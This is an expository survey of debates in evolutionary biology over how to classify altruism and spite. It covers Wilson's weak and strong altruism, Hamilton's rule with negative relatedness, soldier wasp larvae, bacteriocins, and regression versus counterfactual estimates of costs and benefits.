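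Strong altruism has a negative s, so it needs V above 1. In Wilson's example, female insects settle at random and each lay e eggs, and the larvae then mingle. This makes V equal to e. With ten eggs per female, a larva can lose up to nine times what it gives each other larva in the group. Hamilton's rule gives the same limit, because offspring in this model copy their mother's type. A larva therefore has nine siblings with r = 1, while r averages 0 for the other larvae in the group. Wilson thought that the mingling took the case outside the traditional idea of kin selection. But in *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), the doctoral thesis that reprints the article, he conceded that his process could not explain any trait that kin selection could not also explain. He claimed that it enlarged the range of situations in which such traits evolve and made the evolution of weak altruism routine.

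### Why falling behind one's companions might matter

In Wilson's view, producers of a shared good become a smaller share of every group where they live with non-producers, however large the benefit. If a single group were the entire population, they would disappear. They persist because groups with many producers send out more offspring than groups with few. A definition of altruism should reflect both effects, and one based only on the producer's total number of offspring does not. The decline within groups is real, and an observer watching a single group would see it.

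In *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences* (1994), Wilson and Sober argued that groups, like individual organisms, can be "vehicles" of selection, and that kin selection and reciprocity are special cases of group selection. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, they used the term "averaging fallacy" for averaging individuals' fitness across groups and then concluding that whatever spreads must be individually advantageous. Anything that evolves does better on average than its alternatives, so by this method nothing that evolves could be altruistic.

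This is a fair objection to classifying behaviour by the average success of its bearers, including the help they receive. It does not apply to Hamilton's direct fitness effect, which includes only the effect of the actor's behaviour on the actor's own offspring. A warning call that reduces the caller's survival is still altruistic in his scheme, even if callers do well on average because they live among other callers.

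In his thesis, Wilson called the focus on altruism misplaced. He thought the basic question was "do populations maximize collective fitness", and that whether they did so by selfish or altruistic means was secondary.

### The actor's own share

Let an actor pay c to produce a benefit b, which its whole group of n shares equally, itself included. Its share is b/n, so the act changes its fitness by b/n − c. Each companion gains b/n and pays nothing. The actor ends up c behind the others, whatever the values of b and n. (Here c is the outlay before any return. The cost that enters Hamilton's rule is c − b/n, which is negative when the actor gains.)

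With b = 12 and c = 2, the size of the group decides the label.

| Group size | Effect on the actor | Actor compared with companions | Lifetime definition | Wilson's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 2 behind | Mutual benefit | Weak altruism |
| 12 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 behind | Altruism | Strong altruism |

John Pepper introduced the term *whole-group trait* in 2000 for behaviour that benefits the whole group, including the actor. An *other-only trait* benefits only the rest of the group, and is always strongly altruistic because the actor's fitness falls by the full cost, c. A whole-group trait can be weakly or strongly altruistic, depending on the balance of cost and benefit, as *The role of the ecological scaffold* notes for microbes that secrete a shared good.

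The biologist Leonard Nunney proposed a mutation test to tell weak from strong altruism. In the test, one selfish member of a group turns into an altruist while the others stay as they are. The altruism is strong if the mutant's fitness falls and weak if it rises, even though the mutant is then less fit than the members that stayed selfish.

*Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* applied this test to simulations of early life, in which self-copying molecules live on a mineral surface. Molecules that contribute to a shared metabolism count as weak altruists because they also use its products. Molecules that specialise in copying others are strong altruists. When the simulated molecules moved faster, which breaks up clusters of similar molecules, the system that relied on weak altruism survived and the one that relied on strong altruism collapsed. The difference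 between weak and strong altruism therefore has observable consequences, whatever terms are used to describe it.

### Two individuals sharing a benefit

West and colleagues illustrated the disagreement in 2007 with a group of two, the smallest possible. Each member starts with a fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up x (0.4) and creates a benefit of 3x (1.2), which the pair divides equally, so each gets 3x/2 (0.6). A defector gives up nothing. The figures in brackets are for x = 0.4.

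| Pair | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 1 + 2x (1.8) | |
| One of each | 1 + x/2 (1.2) | 1 + 3x/2 (1.6) |
| Two defectors | | 1 (1.0) |

In the mixed pair, the cooperator has 1.2 and its partner has 1.6, so cooperating is altruistic under Wilson's definition. West and colleagues instead compare the cooperator's 1.2 with the 1.0 it would have had by defecting against the same partner. By this comparison, cooperating is mutually beneficial, because the cooperator gains x/2 and its partner gains more. An individual with a cooperating partner also gains x/2 by switching from defecting to cooperating.

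If pairs form at random in a population where a fraction p cooperates, everybody has the same chance p of meeting a cooperator and receiving 3x/2 from it. Cooperators then average 1 + x/2 + 3px/2 and defectors average 1 + 3px/2. Cooperators are x/2 ahead at every value of p, so they take over the population, even though a cooperator does worse than any defector it is paired with.

The same reasoning works for any group size. Under random grouping, cooperators and defectors receive the same help from their companions on average, so their average payoffs differ only by b/n − c. This difference is positive for weak altruism and negative for strong altruism. Cooperators could offset a negative difference only by receiving more help from their companions than defectors do, which random grouping prevents.

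Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, give an example of strong altruism in pairs. Everyone starts with 3, and an altruist loses 1 to give its partner 4. Two altruists get 6 each and two non-altruists get 3 each, while in a mixed pair the altruist gets 2 and its partner 7. Under random pairing, altruists always average 1 less than non-altruists and die out, even though a pair of altruists does twice as well as a pair of non-altruists. For altruism to spread, an altruist's chance of having an altruistic partner must exceed a non-altruist's by more than a quarter, because at exactly a quarter the extra benefit (4 × 1/4) only equals the 1 lost. That excess is r in Hamilton's rule. Kramer and Meunier stress that r must be measured at the altruistic gene itself. Similarity in the rest of the partners' genes gives altruism no advantage if only one partner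 carries the altruistic gene.

*The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) extends the result to groups of varying size and concludes that strong altruists die out whatever the distribution of sizes, unless they assort with one another. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) disputes this, with analysis and simulations in which strong altruism evolves in random groups without an assumption of assortment. The algebra above rules out that outcome when costs and benefits add up and groups dissolve before their members breed, so the result must depend on relaxing some condition. One condition that matters is how long groups last. If a group forms at random and several generations then breed inside it, the descendants of an altruistic founder live together, and altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance.

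### A cooperator that saves its group

In West and colleagues' other example, groups compete with one another. Each of N individuals has one unit of resources. A cooperator puts its unit into a common pool, where it grows to m units, which the group divides equally. More productive groups are more likely to survive or reproduce. A group that contains a cooperator has a relative success of 1, and an all-defector group has a relative success of P < 1. An individual's fitness is its share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's success.

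With N = 5 and m = 2, a lone cooperator gives up its unit and gets back 2/5, or 0.4. The four defectors have 1.4 each, and the group has 6 in total. The results for P = 0.2 are as follows.

| Individual | Share of group resources | Group's success | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0.4/6 | 1 | 0.067 |
| Defector in the same group | 1.4/6 | 1 | 0.233 |
| Member of an all-defector group | 1/5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

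By Wilson's definition the cooperator is an altruist, since it has less than a third of its companions' fitness. West and colleagues call its behaviour mutually beneficial because its fitness of 0.067 is higher than the 0.04 of members of all-defector groups. The cooperator does better than those members whenever m > P(N − 1)/(1 − P), where the right-hand side is 1 for these values. Equivalently, P must be less than m/(m + N − 1), which is one third here. If all-defector groups had half the success of the cooperator's group, their members would get 0.1, more than the cooperator, and the same contribution would be strongly altruistic.

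The example also depends on all-defector groups doing badly even when they compete only with each other, which is plausible if a group's survival depends on its own productivity. But suppose that groups meet in pairs, that P is the success of the less productive group, and that two equal groups split the total success of 1.2 evenly. Two all-defector groups would then have 0.6 each, their members would get 0.12, and the lone cooperator would have done better to defect. Whether the cooperator gains can therefore depend on what would have happened to its group without it, which we cannot learn by comparing it with its companions.

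West and colleagues built this case to represent theoretical models of strong reciprocity in humans. In a model that Herbert Gintis published in 2000, strong reciprocators cooperate and punish those who don't, while self-interested agents do neither. Gintis called the reciprocators altruistic because they benefit unrelated individuals at a cost to themselves. But cooperation also makes the whole group, including the reciprocator, more likely to survive. In a 2003 model by Robert Boyd and colleagues, groups contest territories in pairs and the one with more cooperators wins, so a single extra cooperator can secure the territory for its group, itself included. The behaviour called altruism in both models is therefore what Wilson calls weak altruism, and it may be in the actor's own interest.

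West and colleagues do not claim to have proved that strong reciprocators gain overall. The models rely on simulation, and reciprocators in them may also benefit others who share their disposition. For punishment, West and colleagues found it unclear how much direct and indirect benefits each contribute, and they called for a detailed analysis.

### Where the competition takes place

The pair example, like Wilson's own model, assumes that a pair with more resources leaves more offspring. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* points out that individuals in Wilson's model acquire their fitness locally but compete with the whole population.

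If each pair instead has room for exactly two surviving offspring, the cooperator in the mixed pair, with 1.2 of the pair's 2.8 units, leaves 0.86 offspring and its partner leaves 1.14. Had it defected, each would have left one. The cooperator now loses in absolute terms and its partner gains, so the act is altruistic under both definitions, and selection eliminates it when pairs form at random. Cooperating also reduces the actor's offspring when its partner cooperates, from 1.14 to 1. Because the behaviour itself is the same as before, a biologist has to know whether more productive groups contribute more offspring to the wider population before applying either label.

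### The exchange of 2007 and 2008, and the question of equivalence

Alan Grafen argued in 1984 for measuring success against the whole breeding population, but he also wrote that the difference between the two approaches was "purely didactic". West and colleagues quoted that remark at the head of their 2007 review, then argued that the weak-altruism definition causes real confusion, because a behaviour can count as altruistic under it when selection favours that behaviour through the actor's own gain.

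The algebra gives some support to Fletcher and Doebeli's denial that weak and strong altruism differ fundamentally. If the actor is counted as a member of the group it helps, then in random groups of n the proportion of cooperators is on average 1/n higher in a cooperator's group than in a defector's, so a whole-group trait spreads when b × 1/n > c. Assortment raises this difference above 1/n and allows costlier traits to spread. On this view, weak altruism is the case in which a small amount of assortment is enough. West and colleagues instead treat the actor's own share as a direct benefit, which seems better for explanation, because a producer that gains from its own share would gain even if no other individual carried the gene.

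*What is altruism?* (2004), by Benjamin Kerr, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Marcus Feldman, uses a trait-group model to compare definitions of altruism. It shows that the definitions differ over who receives the benefit and how to assess the cost, and that writers who start from different definitions therefore reach different conclusions about when altruism evolves. Weak altruism, for example, evolves in randomly formed groups, but in the simple model strong altruism does not.

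Wilson replied to the 2007 review in the same journal, saying it made three errors about group selection and calling for pluralism among equivalent frameworks. West and colleagues denied the errors in the January 2008 issue. By then they were arguing mainly about which approach was more useful. They held that kin-selection models are easier to apply to particular organisms, including Wilson's own examples, and that group selection has no formal theory and often leads to wasted effort.

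In simple models, both sides' calculations give the same result. Take random pairs with x = 0.4 and half the population cooperating. At the individual level, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 1.3, so the cooperators' share rises from 50% to 53.6%. At the group level, selection within mixed pairs lowers their share by 3.6 percentage points, while the greater output of cooperative pairs raises it by 7.1, which again gives 53.6% after rounding. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) makes the same point in general: the definitions predict identical changes in gene frequency but differ in how they interpret the behaviour. Smith uses "KS-altruism" for the kin-selection sense and "ML-altruism" for the multilevel one, which is clumsy but prevents misunderstanding.

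Biologists still disagree about how far the equivalence extends. According to Kramer and Meunier, most accept it, though the number of dissenters has grown. The usual proof takes the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes over one generation, and splits it either into direct and indirect effects or into effects within and between groups. The split by groups requires groups that do not overlap, so it does not fit a meadow, where each plant has its own set of neighbours. It also defines a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members, so the proof does not cover the different process in which groups reproduce as units by founding daughter groups. Smith adds that the translation is straightforward when the effect of helping doesn't depend on what the partner does. When it does, the two sides disagree about whether the defenders' regression methods still yield meaningful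 costs and benefits.

In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), Wilson regarded the matter as mostly settled in his favour. He treats equivalence as common ground and takes it to mean that the theories that seemed to replace group selection only offered other ways of accounting for the same causes. Supporters of kin selection can accept the mathematics and still find their own version more useful, as West and colleagues did.

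### What is a matter of words and what is a matter of fact

Both sides agree that the cooperator in the mixed pair gets 1.2, that its partner gets 1.6 and that the cooperator would have got 1.0 by defecting, so whether to call it an altruist is a choice of words. Hamilton's comparison is useful for separating behaviour that an actor's own gain can explain from behaviour that needs assortment. Wilson's identifies behaviour that free-riders can undermine from inside a group, which helps predict whether a cooperative group will stay cooperative.

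It is a matter of fact how much of the benefit comes back to the actor, how groups form, where their members compete, and what historically produced a trait. In *Group Selection Is Dead! Long Live Group Selection*, the philosophers of biology Shavit and Millstein (2008) examined a dispute between E. O. Wilson and Richard Dawkins over eusociality, the way of life of ants and other insects in whose colonies most members do not breed. The two biologists described their models as interchangeable but disagreed deeply about the role of group selection. Shavit and Millstein concluded that this was a factual disagreement about which processes had caused eusociality.

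An experiment can also appear to measure an actor's absolute loss when it measures only its loss relative to the group. If a microbiologist grows iron-scavenging producers and non-producers in the same flask and finds that the non-producers multiply faster, she has measured c. The non-producers would multiply faster whether the altruism was weak or strong. To find out whether the producers lose in absolute terms, she has to compare how a cell does as a producer with how it would do as a non-producer among the same neighbours.

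## Who counts as a recipient: the dispute over spite

Biologists disagree about whose gains and losses to count when classifying an act as spite (−/−), in which both actor and recipient lose. An animal that harms a rival leaves more food, space or mates, which may benefit its relatives, strangers or the animal itself. The same act can therefore be classed as spite, selfishness or altruism, depending on which beneficiaries an observer includes.

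In a 1970 paper in *Nature*, Hamilton noted that animals often attack, evict or eat members of their own species, and that the attacker's gain easily explains why. He asked whether harm could also be adaptive in itself, so that an animal would accept a loss to inflict a bigger one. In his 1964 diagram, he had marked this behaviour "Counter-selected" because he assumed that relatedness lies between 0 and 1.

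### Relatedness below zero

If relatedness measures similarity against an average, some individuals must fall below the average. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, write Hamilton's 1970 measure as

R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄).

Q is the probability that the actor and the recipient carry identical copies of a gene, and Q̄ is the average of that probability over the reference population. The 1 stands for the actor's similarity to itself. R is therefore negative when Q is less than Q̄.

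Suppose that an animal's similarity to its victim is 0 and its average similarity to the other competitors is 0.2. Then R = (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = −0.25. If the animal pays 1 to inflict a loss of 5, Hamilton's rule gives

−1 + (−0.25 × −5) = −1 + 1.25 = +0.25,

so selection favours the act. The gain comes from what happens to the places that the two animals lose. If the next generation has a fixed number of places, the 6 units that actor and victim lose between them go to the other competitors. These carry the actor's gene with probability 0.2, so the gene gains 1.2 copies for the one it loses. (The net gain is 0.2 copies rather than 0.25 because R includes a division by 0.8, which does not affect the sign.)

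The result depends heavily on who the other competitors are. In *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (Krupp and Maciejewski, 2022), the same unrelated victim has an R of −4 when the actor's similarity to its neighbours is 0.8. Selection would then favour harm that lowers the actor's fitness by up to four times as much as it lowers the victim's.

Hamilton expected spite to be rare because it requires negative relatedness, an accurate way to identify suitable victims, and little or no loss of fitness to the actor. Foster and colleagues explain that sparing relatives and harming everyone else gives spite little advantage, because non-relatives usually far outnumber recognisable relatives and so are only slightly less related to the actor than average. If one competitor in a hundred is a full sibling and the rest are unrelated, the unrelated ones have a relatedness (R) of about −0.005.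 For selection to favour attacking one of them, the attack would have to reduce the victim's fitness by about 200 times as much as the actor's.

A greenbeard gene can produce much more negative relatedness, because its carriers recognise non-carriers directly. In the simplest model, each animal has one copy of each gene and carriers attack only non-carriers. If the gene has frequency p, the relatedness of a victim to its attacker is −p/(1 − p), which is −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries the gene and −4 when four fifths do. Hamilton showed in 1971 that such a gene spreads only if p exceeds the attacker's loss of fitness divided by the sum of the attacker's and the victim's losses. With losses of 1 and 5, the threshold is one sixth, so a new mutation would die out unless chance or some other advantage first raised it above that frequency. The threshold disappears when the attacker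 loses no fitness, as for the sterile fire-ant workers that kill queens without the b variant.

Foster and colleagues suspect that spite may be more common between genes than between animals, since a gene can use a toxin and an antidote to single out non-carriers. The *Medea* gene in flour beetles, for example, causes a mother's offspring to die if they have not inherited it. But if the deaths leave more food for the surviving siblings, the benefit may be direct and the action selfish.

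### Harming a rival to help a relative

The entomologist E. O. Wilson proposed another route to spite in *Sociobiology* (1975). He pointed out that a gene for spite can spread if the harm allows a relative of the actor to prosper enough to make up for the losses. Foster and colleagues call this Wilsonian spite, to distinguish it from Hamiltonian spite, in which the victim is negatively related to the actor. They express Wilson's condition as

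c_A + c_R r_R < b_X r_X,

where c_A is the actor's cost, c_R the victim's loss and b_X the gain of a third party X. The two values of r are the actor's relatedness to the victim and to the third party.

The victim can be a relative here, as long as the third party is a closer one. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. These eggs would develop into the egg-eater's nephews, to which she is related by about 0.15. For each nephew lost, the colony rears one of the queen's sons, who is the egg-eater's brother and related to her by 0.25. She loses almost nothing, since she would hardly have reproduced anyway, and her inclusive fitness rises by about 0.10 for every egg eaten.

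In several ant species, workers kill male brood, which leaves more of the colony's resources for females. Male ants have no father, so in a colony with a single, once-mated queen, a worker is related to her sisters by 3/4 and to her brothers by only 1/4. If a sister replaces each brother killed, the worker gains 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per replacement.

Both examples can naturally be described as altruism towards the favoured relative, and Foster and colleagues report that two fellow researchers on social insects did so. Foster's group kept the term "spite" to distinguish harming a relative's competitor from helping the relative directly. Ant workers could have shown altruism in the ordinary sense by feeding their sisters more, but the evidence indicated that they killed males instead.

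Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, argued that Hamiltonian spite also overlaps with altruism. In a population of constant size, one individual can leave more surviving offspring only if another leaves fewer. An act that costs the actor and harms one class of individuals must therefore benefit another class, and an altruistic act must harm some class.

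They illustrate this with populations in which four adults each produce two young, and only four of the eight young survive to adulthood. Two of the adults belong to a grey family and two to a white one. If a grey adult gives up one of its young to destroy both young of a white adult, three grey and two white young remain. If it instead gives up one to help its grey relative raise five young rather than two, there are six grey and four white young. In both cases 60% of the young are grey, so the grey family can expect 2.4 of the four adult places instead of 2.

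The earlier numerical example can be calculated under either account of spite. In Hamilton's version, the victim loses 5 at a relatedness of −0.25, which gives −1 + 1.25. In Wilson's version, the other competitors gain 6 at a relatedness of +0.2, measured against the victim, which gives −1 + 1.2. Lehmann and colleagues regard the choice between them as a matter of taste. Wilsonian spite is therefore altruism towards the third party, but so is Hamiltonian spite whenever the number of places is fixed.

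If the third party is the actor's own offspring, the gain is part of the actor's direct fitness. Moorhen parents punish chicks that keep demanding food, which presumably benefits the rest of the brood. The punished chick is harmed, but the parent raises more young overall, so Foster and colleagues do not regard this as spite.

### Primary and secondary recipients

If almost every costly harmful act also helps someone, the labels are useful only if they are based on some of the act's effects. Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, proposed using only the *primary* effects, which are the effects of the interaction itself on the actor and the individuals it acts on. The *secondary* recipients, who feel "the effects of the effects", are competitors who gain or lose afterwards because the interaction has changed the number of young competing for places.

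Krupp reasons that natural selection shapes a trait mainly to fit its primary recipients. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases both iron-scavenging siderophores and *bacteriocins*, toxins that kill susceptible bacteria. If the population cannot grow, both products help some cells and harm others, so counting all their effects does not distinguish them. Judged by their primary effects, siderophore production is altruistic and bacteriocin production is spiteful, assuming that both reduce the producer's lifetime fitness. The distinction matters for predicting when each trait evolves. Siderophore production should increase as competition becomes more global and neighbours more closely related, whereas bacteriocin production should increase when competition is local and neighbours are moderately related.

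Patel and colleagues accept the distinction between primary and secondary recipients, but object to leaving the actor's secondary gains out of its own total. For example, five unrelated animals might compete for a fixed number of places. One gives up 1 unit to make a randomly chosen rival lose 5. The 6 units they lose are then shared equally among all five, at 1.2 each.

| What the observer counts | Actor | Victim | Three others, in total | Label |
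|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary effects only | −1 | −5 | not counted | Spite |
| Total effects | +0.2 | −3.8 | +3.6 | Selfishness |

Hamilton's formula can make this act look like spite too. The actor's similarity is 1 to itself and 0 to the four others, so the average over all five is 0.2. The victim's R is again −0.25, and the rule again gives +0.25. In the earlier example, however, the 0.2 was the other competitors' chance of carrying the actor's gene, and they received all the benefit. Here the 0.2 comes from counting the actor as one of the five, and the apparent indirect benefit is the actor's own share of the reduced competition.

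In a population of N unrelated individuals, this way of counting gives everyone else an R of −1/(N − 1). Hamilton and several later theorists therefore predicted that animals in very small populations might evolve *indiscriminate spite*, harm directed at anybody. Patel and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the actor, the primary recipients and the secondary recipients separate. Relatedness to the victims is then

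R₁ = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂),

where Q₁ is the actor's similarity to the primary recipients and Q₂ its similarity to the secondary ones. An animal that attacks at random is as similar to its victims as to the bystanders, so R₁ is 0 and selection can favour the attack only through a direct gain. Spite therefore requires some way of directing harm at individuals less similar to the actor than the bystanders are.

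Patel and colleagues tested this reasoning on Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker's 1979 model of "super-territories", in which animals hold more land than they need. This reduces their fecundity and leaves their neighbours with less land, which Knowlton and Parker interpreted as spite. Selection on territory size stops at 1/(aN), where a is the fecundity lost per unit of territory and N is the population size. With a at 0.05, that is 2 units in a population of 10 and 0.2 in a population of 100.

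Both ways of counting produce the same territory size. But a larger territory also reduces the competition for space that the owner's offspring face in the next generation. When all offspring disperse at random, this benefit exactly offsets the loss of fecundity at the final size, and exceeds it while territories are still growing towards that size. The animals gain surviving offspring by taking more land, so Patel and colleagues class the behaviour as selfish. Under Krupp's criterion it would be spite, because the immediate effect on the owner is a loss.

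Both sides agree on which traits will spread. Krupp's primary effects are easier to measure, and they describe what a trait does to its target. But an actor with a primary loss may still gain overall, so a minus sign for the actor in Krupp's scheme does not show whether kinship is needed to explain the behaviour. The signs used by Patel and colleagues do show this, and they follow the same rule as the lifetime definition of altruism.

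Their rule also fits how Hamilton treated the suspected examples of spite he knew of. Before pupating, some mosquito larvae kill all the other larvae nearby without eating them. Hamilton noted that the killer would otherwise be a helpless pupa among larvae that might eat it. Male bowerbirds wreck the structures that rivals build to attract females, which reduces the rivals' mating success. Foster and colleagues list 13 later claims of spite, including gulls that kill chicks without eating them and monkeys that harass mating couples, and conclude that the actor probably benefits in each case. In long-lived animals, such benefits may take years to appear, which is why sterile insects are easier to classify.

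Male fig wasps, which fight one another over the females inside a single fig, had also been proposed as an example of spite. They fight more intensely when the fig holds fewer males, and each survivor then gets a larger share of the benefit. Patel and colleagues consider this fighting extreme selfishness unless the males can tell relatives from strangers.

Local competition can also favour true spite. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Gardner and West showed that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had assumed. They also showed that local competition strengthens selection for spite, though it weakens selection for altruism between relatives. The actor's relatives gain from the victim's removal if they compete with it. If competition extends over the whole population, most of the benefit goes to unrelated animals.

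Krupp and Maciejewski applied the same reasoning to help, where the secondary recipients are the neighbours that the recipient crowds out. Suppose an actor has a similarity of 0.8 to the recipient and to its own neighbours. If the recipient stays at home, it gains at the expense of the actor's other relatives, so R is 0 and altruism cannot evolve. If the recipient moves away and competes with strangers, R is 4, so selection would favour help that lowers the actor's fitness by more than it raises the recipient's. In their island model, spite was comparably extreme in only one of 15 conditions, when the actor and victim both stayed on the island where they were born and the actor could recognise the victim as non-kin. They expect such conditions to be rare.

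### Soldier larvae in parasitic wasps

The best-studied animal candidate for spite is *Copidosoma floridanum*, a small wasp that develops inside caterpillars. A female commonly lays one male and one female egg in the same host, and each egg divides into a clone of many larvae. Most larvae mature and reproduce, but some become soldiers, which attack competitors with specialised mandibles and die in the host without reproducing.

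Biologists have proposed two explanations for the soldiers. According to the brood-benefit hypothesis, soldiers benefit all their siblings, for example by attacking other parasitoids that have invaded the host. This would make them altruists, like worker bees. According to the sex-ratio-conflict hypothesis, soldiers kill siblings of the opposite sex so that their own clone gets more of the food. Female soldiers would then be spiteful towards their brothers.

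A female soldier can gain genetically by killing her brothers. She is genetically identical to the other females in her clone but related to her brothers by only 1/4, so she gains 0.75 if one sister survives in place of one brother. A few males can fertilise many females, so the sisters lose little when most of the males die. In *Spiteful soldiers and sex ratio conflict in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps* (2007), Gardner, Hardy and colleagues modelled the soldiers' evolution and favoured classifying the killing as spite. Gardner told The New York Times (2007) that the female soldiers eat the males "so that the females can take more of the resources."

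If the soldiers evolved through this conflict, female eggs should produce more of them than male eggs. Giron et al. (2007) report that female eggs produce nearly all the soldiers, while male eggs produce only a few, late in the host's development. The soldiers kill many of their brothers, and the adults that emerge are mostly female. Researchers had described this pattern in the 1990s, so the model accounted for it but did not predict it. Male clones also produce few soldiers when they have a host to themselves. This is a difficulty for the brood-benefit hypothesis, since a male brood would presumably need defending as much as a female one.

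In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) found that soldiers were more aggressive towards closer relatives. Something besides relatedness must therefore influence the choice of victim, because if relatedness alone determined it, a soldier would be at least as likely to attack an unrelated larva as a brother. This does not rule out sex-ratio conflict, because a brother is still less closely related to the soldier than her clone sisters are. Rautiala and Gardner, in *Intragenomic conflict over soldier allocation in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps*, still describe the soldiers' function as a source of controversy.

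The classification also depends on what counts as the actor. Lehmann and colleagues treat all the offspring of one parent as a single actor because they carry the same gene lineage, so they classify the soldiers' attacks as selfish: the attacks benefit the attacker's lineage. If the actor is the individual larva, she leaves no offspring, and her clone sisters receive the benefit. As with a sterile worker, the direct effect on her is negative only if she is compared with a larva that develops into a reproductive adult. Spite in the strict −/− sense therefore applies more clearly to becoming a soldier than to any single attack.

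### Bacteriocins

Bacteriocins allow a more direct experiment, because microbiologists can control which strains compete and on what scale. A strain that carries the gene for a bacteriocin is also immune to it, so the toxin kills only other strains. Immunity therefore spares the producing cell's kin without the cell having to recognise them.

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, varied the scale of competition between strains at high and at intermediate relatedness. The toxin-producing genotypes did better when competition was local than when it was global, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness. These conditions select against indiscriminate altruism. The result for relatedness makes sense because a cell surrounded only by its own clone has no competitors to poison, while the toxin of a cell with hardly any clonemates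 nearby mostly benefits other survivors.

The experiment supports the theory about when harming should spread, and West and Gardner, in *Altruism, spite, and greenbeards*, consider the question of whether spite exists in nature resolved by recent work. But a genotype's success does not show whether an individual cell gains or loses by producing the toxin. A producer that survives may benefit from reduced competition, and the harm would then be selfish if that benefit exceeded the cost of making the toxin. If a cell has to burst to release its toxin, it cannot recover the cost, and its clonemates receive the entire benefit. The act is then spiteful if the actor is the cell and selfish if the actor is the clone.

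## How the costs and benefits are calculated

Once biologists agree on who the actor and the recipients are, they need values for the benefit b and the cost c. They can estimate how many offspring each party would have had if the actor had behaved differently, or they can record the genes and offspring numbers of a whole population and fit an equation to them. The two methods give the same answer when every act has a fixed effect that adds to the others, and when animals do not choose partners by how well those partners are doing. Otherwise, biologists can classify the same act differently depending on the method they use.

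### Changing one behaviour and nothing else

The *counterfactual* method compares what happens when the actor performs a behaviour with what happens when it doesn't, while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The cost is the number of offspring the actor loses by acting, and the benefit is the number the recipient gains. West and colleagues used this method for their pair of a cooperator and a defector.

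A mathematical model can compare exactly what happens when an individual helps and when it doesn't. Biologists in the field can't watch the same bird do both in one season, but they can remove helpers from some nests, leave others alone, and compare the averages. This captures only part of the quantity in Hamilton's rule, the change in expected lifetime offspring. The mathematician Benjamin Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, doubts that anyone can measure that quantity, since an animal's reproductive success depends on too many unknown events.

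### Fitting an equation to a population

The regression method avoids this difficulty by starting from what has already happened. Its best-known version comes from Queller (1992), in *A general model for kin selection*. Give each individual a value g, which is 1 if it carries the gene for the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let g′ be the average value among its social partners. Then write the individual's fitness, w, as

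w = α − Cg + Bg′ + e.

Here α is a baseline fitness common to everyone, and e is the part of the individual's fitness that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient −C is the difference in fitness between carriers and non-carriers with the same kind of partner. B is the difference in fitness between having a carrier and a non-carrier as partner, for individuals with the same gene themselves. Both −C and B are *partial regression coefficients*. The values of α, B and C are those that minimise the sum of the squared e values. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, replace g with the frequency of the gene within each individual, which can take values between 0 and 1.

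Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation, by which a gene becomes more common when its covariance with fitness is positive. Taking the covariance of each term with g removes α, because it is constant, and e, because least-squares fitting leaves it uncorrelated with g. What remains, divided by the variance of g, is

BR − C, with R = Cov(g′, g)/Var(g).

The gene increases if and only if BR is greater than C. This holds for any set of genes and offspring numbers, whatever produced them, and it underlies the claim of Gardner, West and Wild (2011), in *The genetical theory of kin selection*, that Hamilton's rule is fully general. The signs of B and C determine how the trait is classified. It is altruism if both are positive, selfishness if both are negative, mutual benefit if B is positive and C is negative, and spite if B is negative and C is positive.

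### When animals choose partners by their fitness

In a 2010 *Nature* paper, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, with E. O. Wilson, questioned the value of inclusive fitness. One of the replies, signed by 137 biologists, stated that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection (Woodford, 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (Allen, Nowak and Wilson, 2013) traced this claim to the regression method and used three invented traits to show how the method can mislabel behaviour.

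A *hanger-on* seeks out a partner of high fitness and has no effect on it. A *jealous* animal attacks a partner of high fitness, which reduces its own number of offspring from 1 to 0 and its victim's from 5 to 4. A *nurse* helps a partner of low fitness, which reduces its own number of offspring from 1 to 0.5 and raises its partner's from 0 to 0.5, where half an offspring means an even chance of having one.

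Suppose ten animals live in five pairs, and only one of the ten has the trait. The eight animals in the other pairs have one offspring each. The hanger-on also has one, and its partner has five.

| Trait | Effect of the act on actor and partner | Counterfactual label | Regression result | Regression label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanger-on | 0 and 0 | Not social | C = 0, B = 4 | Help at no cost |
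| Jealous | −1 and −1 | Spite | C = 1, B = 3 | Altruism |
| Nurse | −0.5 and +0.5 | Altruism | C = 0.5, B = −0.5 | Spite |

The jealous animal's victim still has 4 offspring after the attack, 3 more than an ordinary animal, so B is 3. Having a jealous partner correlates with high fitness in this population only because jealous animals pick successful victims and harm them little. In Allen and colleagues' example population for the hanger-on, C is below zero, so the regression classifies the behaviour as mutual benefit.

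The method mislabels the jealous trait as altruism but still gives the right direction of selection. With one carrier among ten animals, R is −1/9, and BR − C is −1/3 − 1 = −4/3. The attacker has no offspring and the other nine average 12/9, so the actual difference is also −4/3, and the gene declines. If jealous animals attacked at random, most victims would fall from 1 offspring to 0, B would be close to −1, and the regression would classify the trait as spite.

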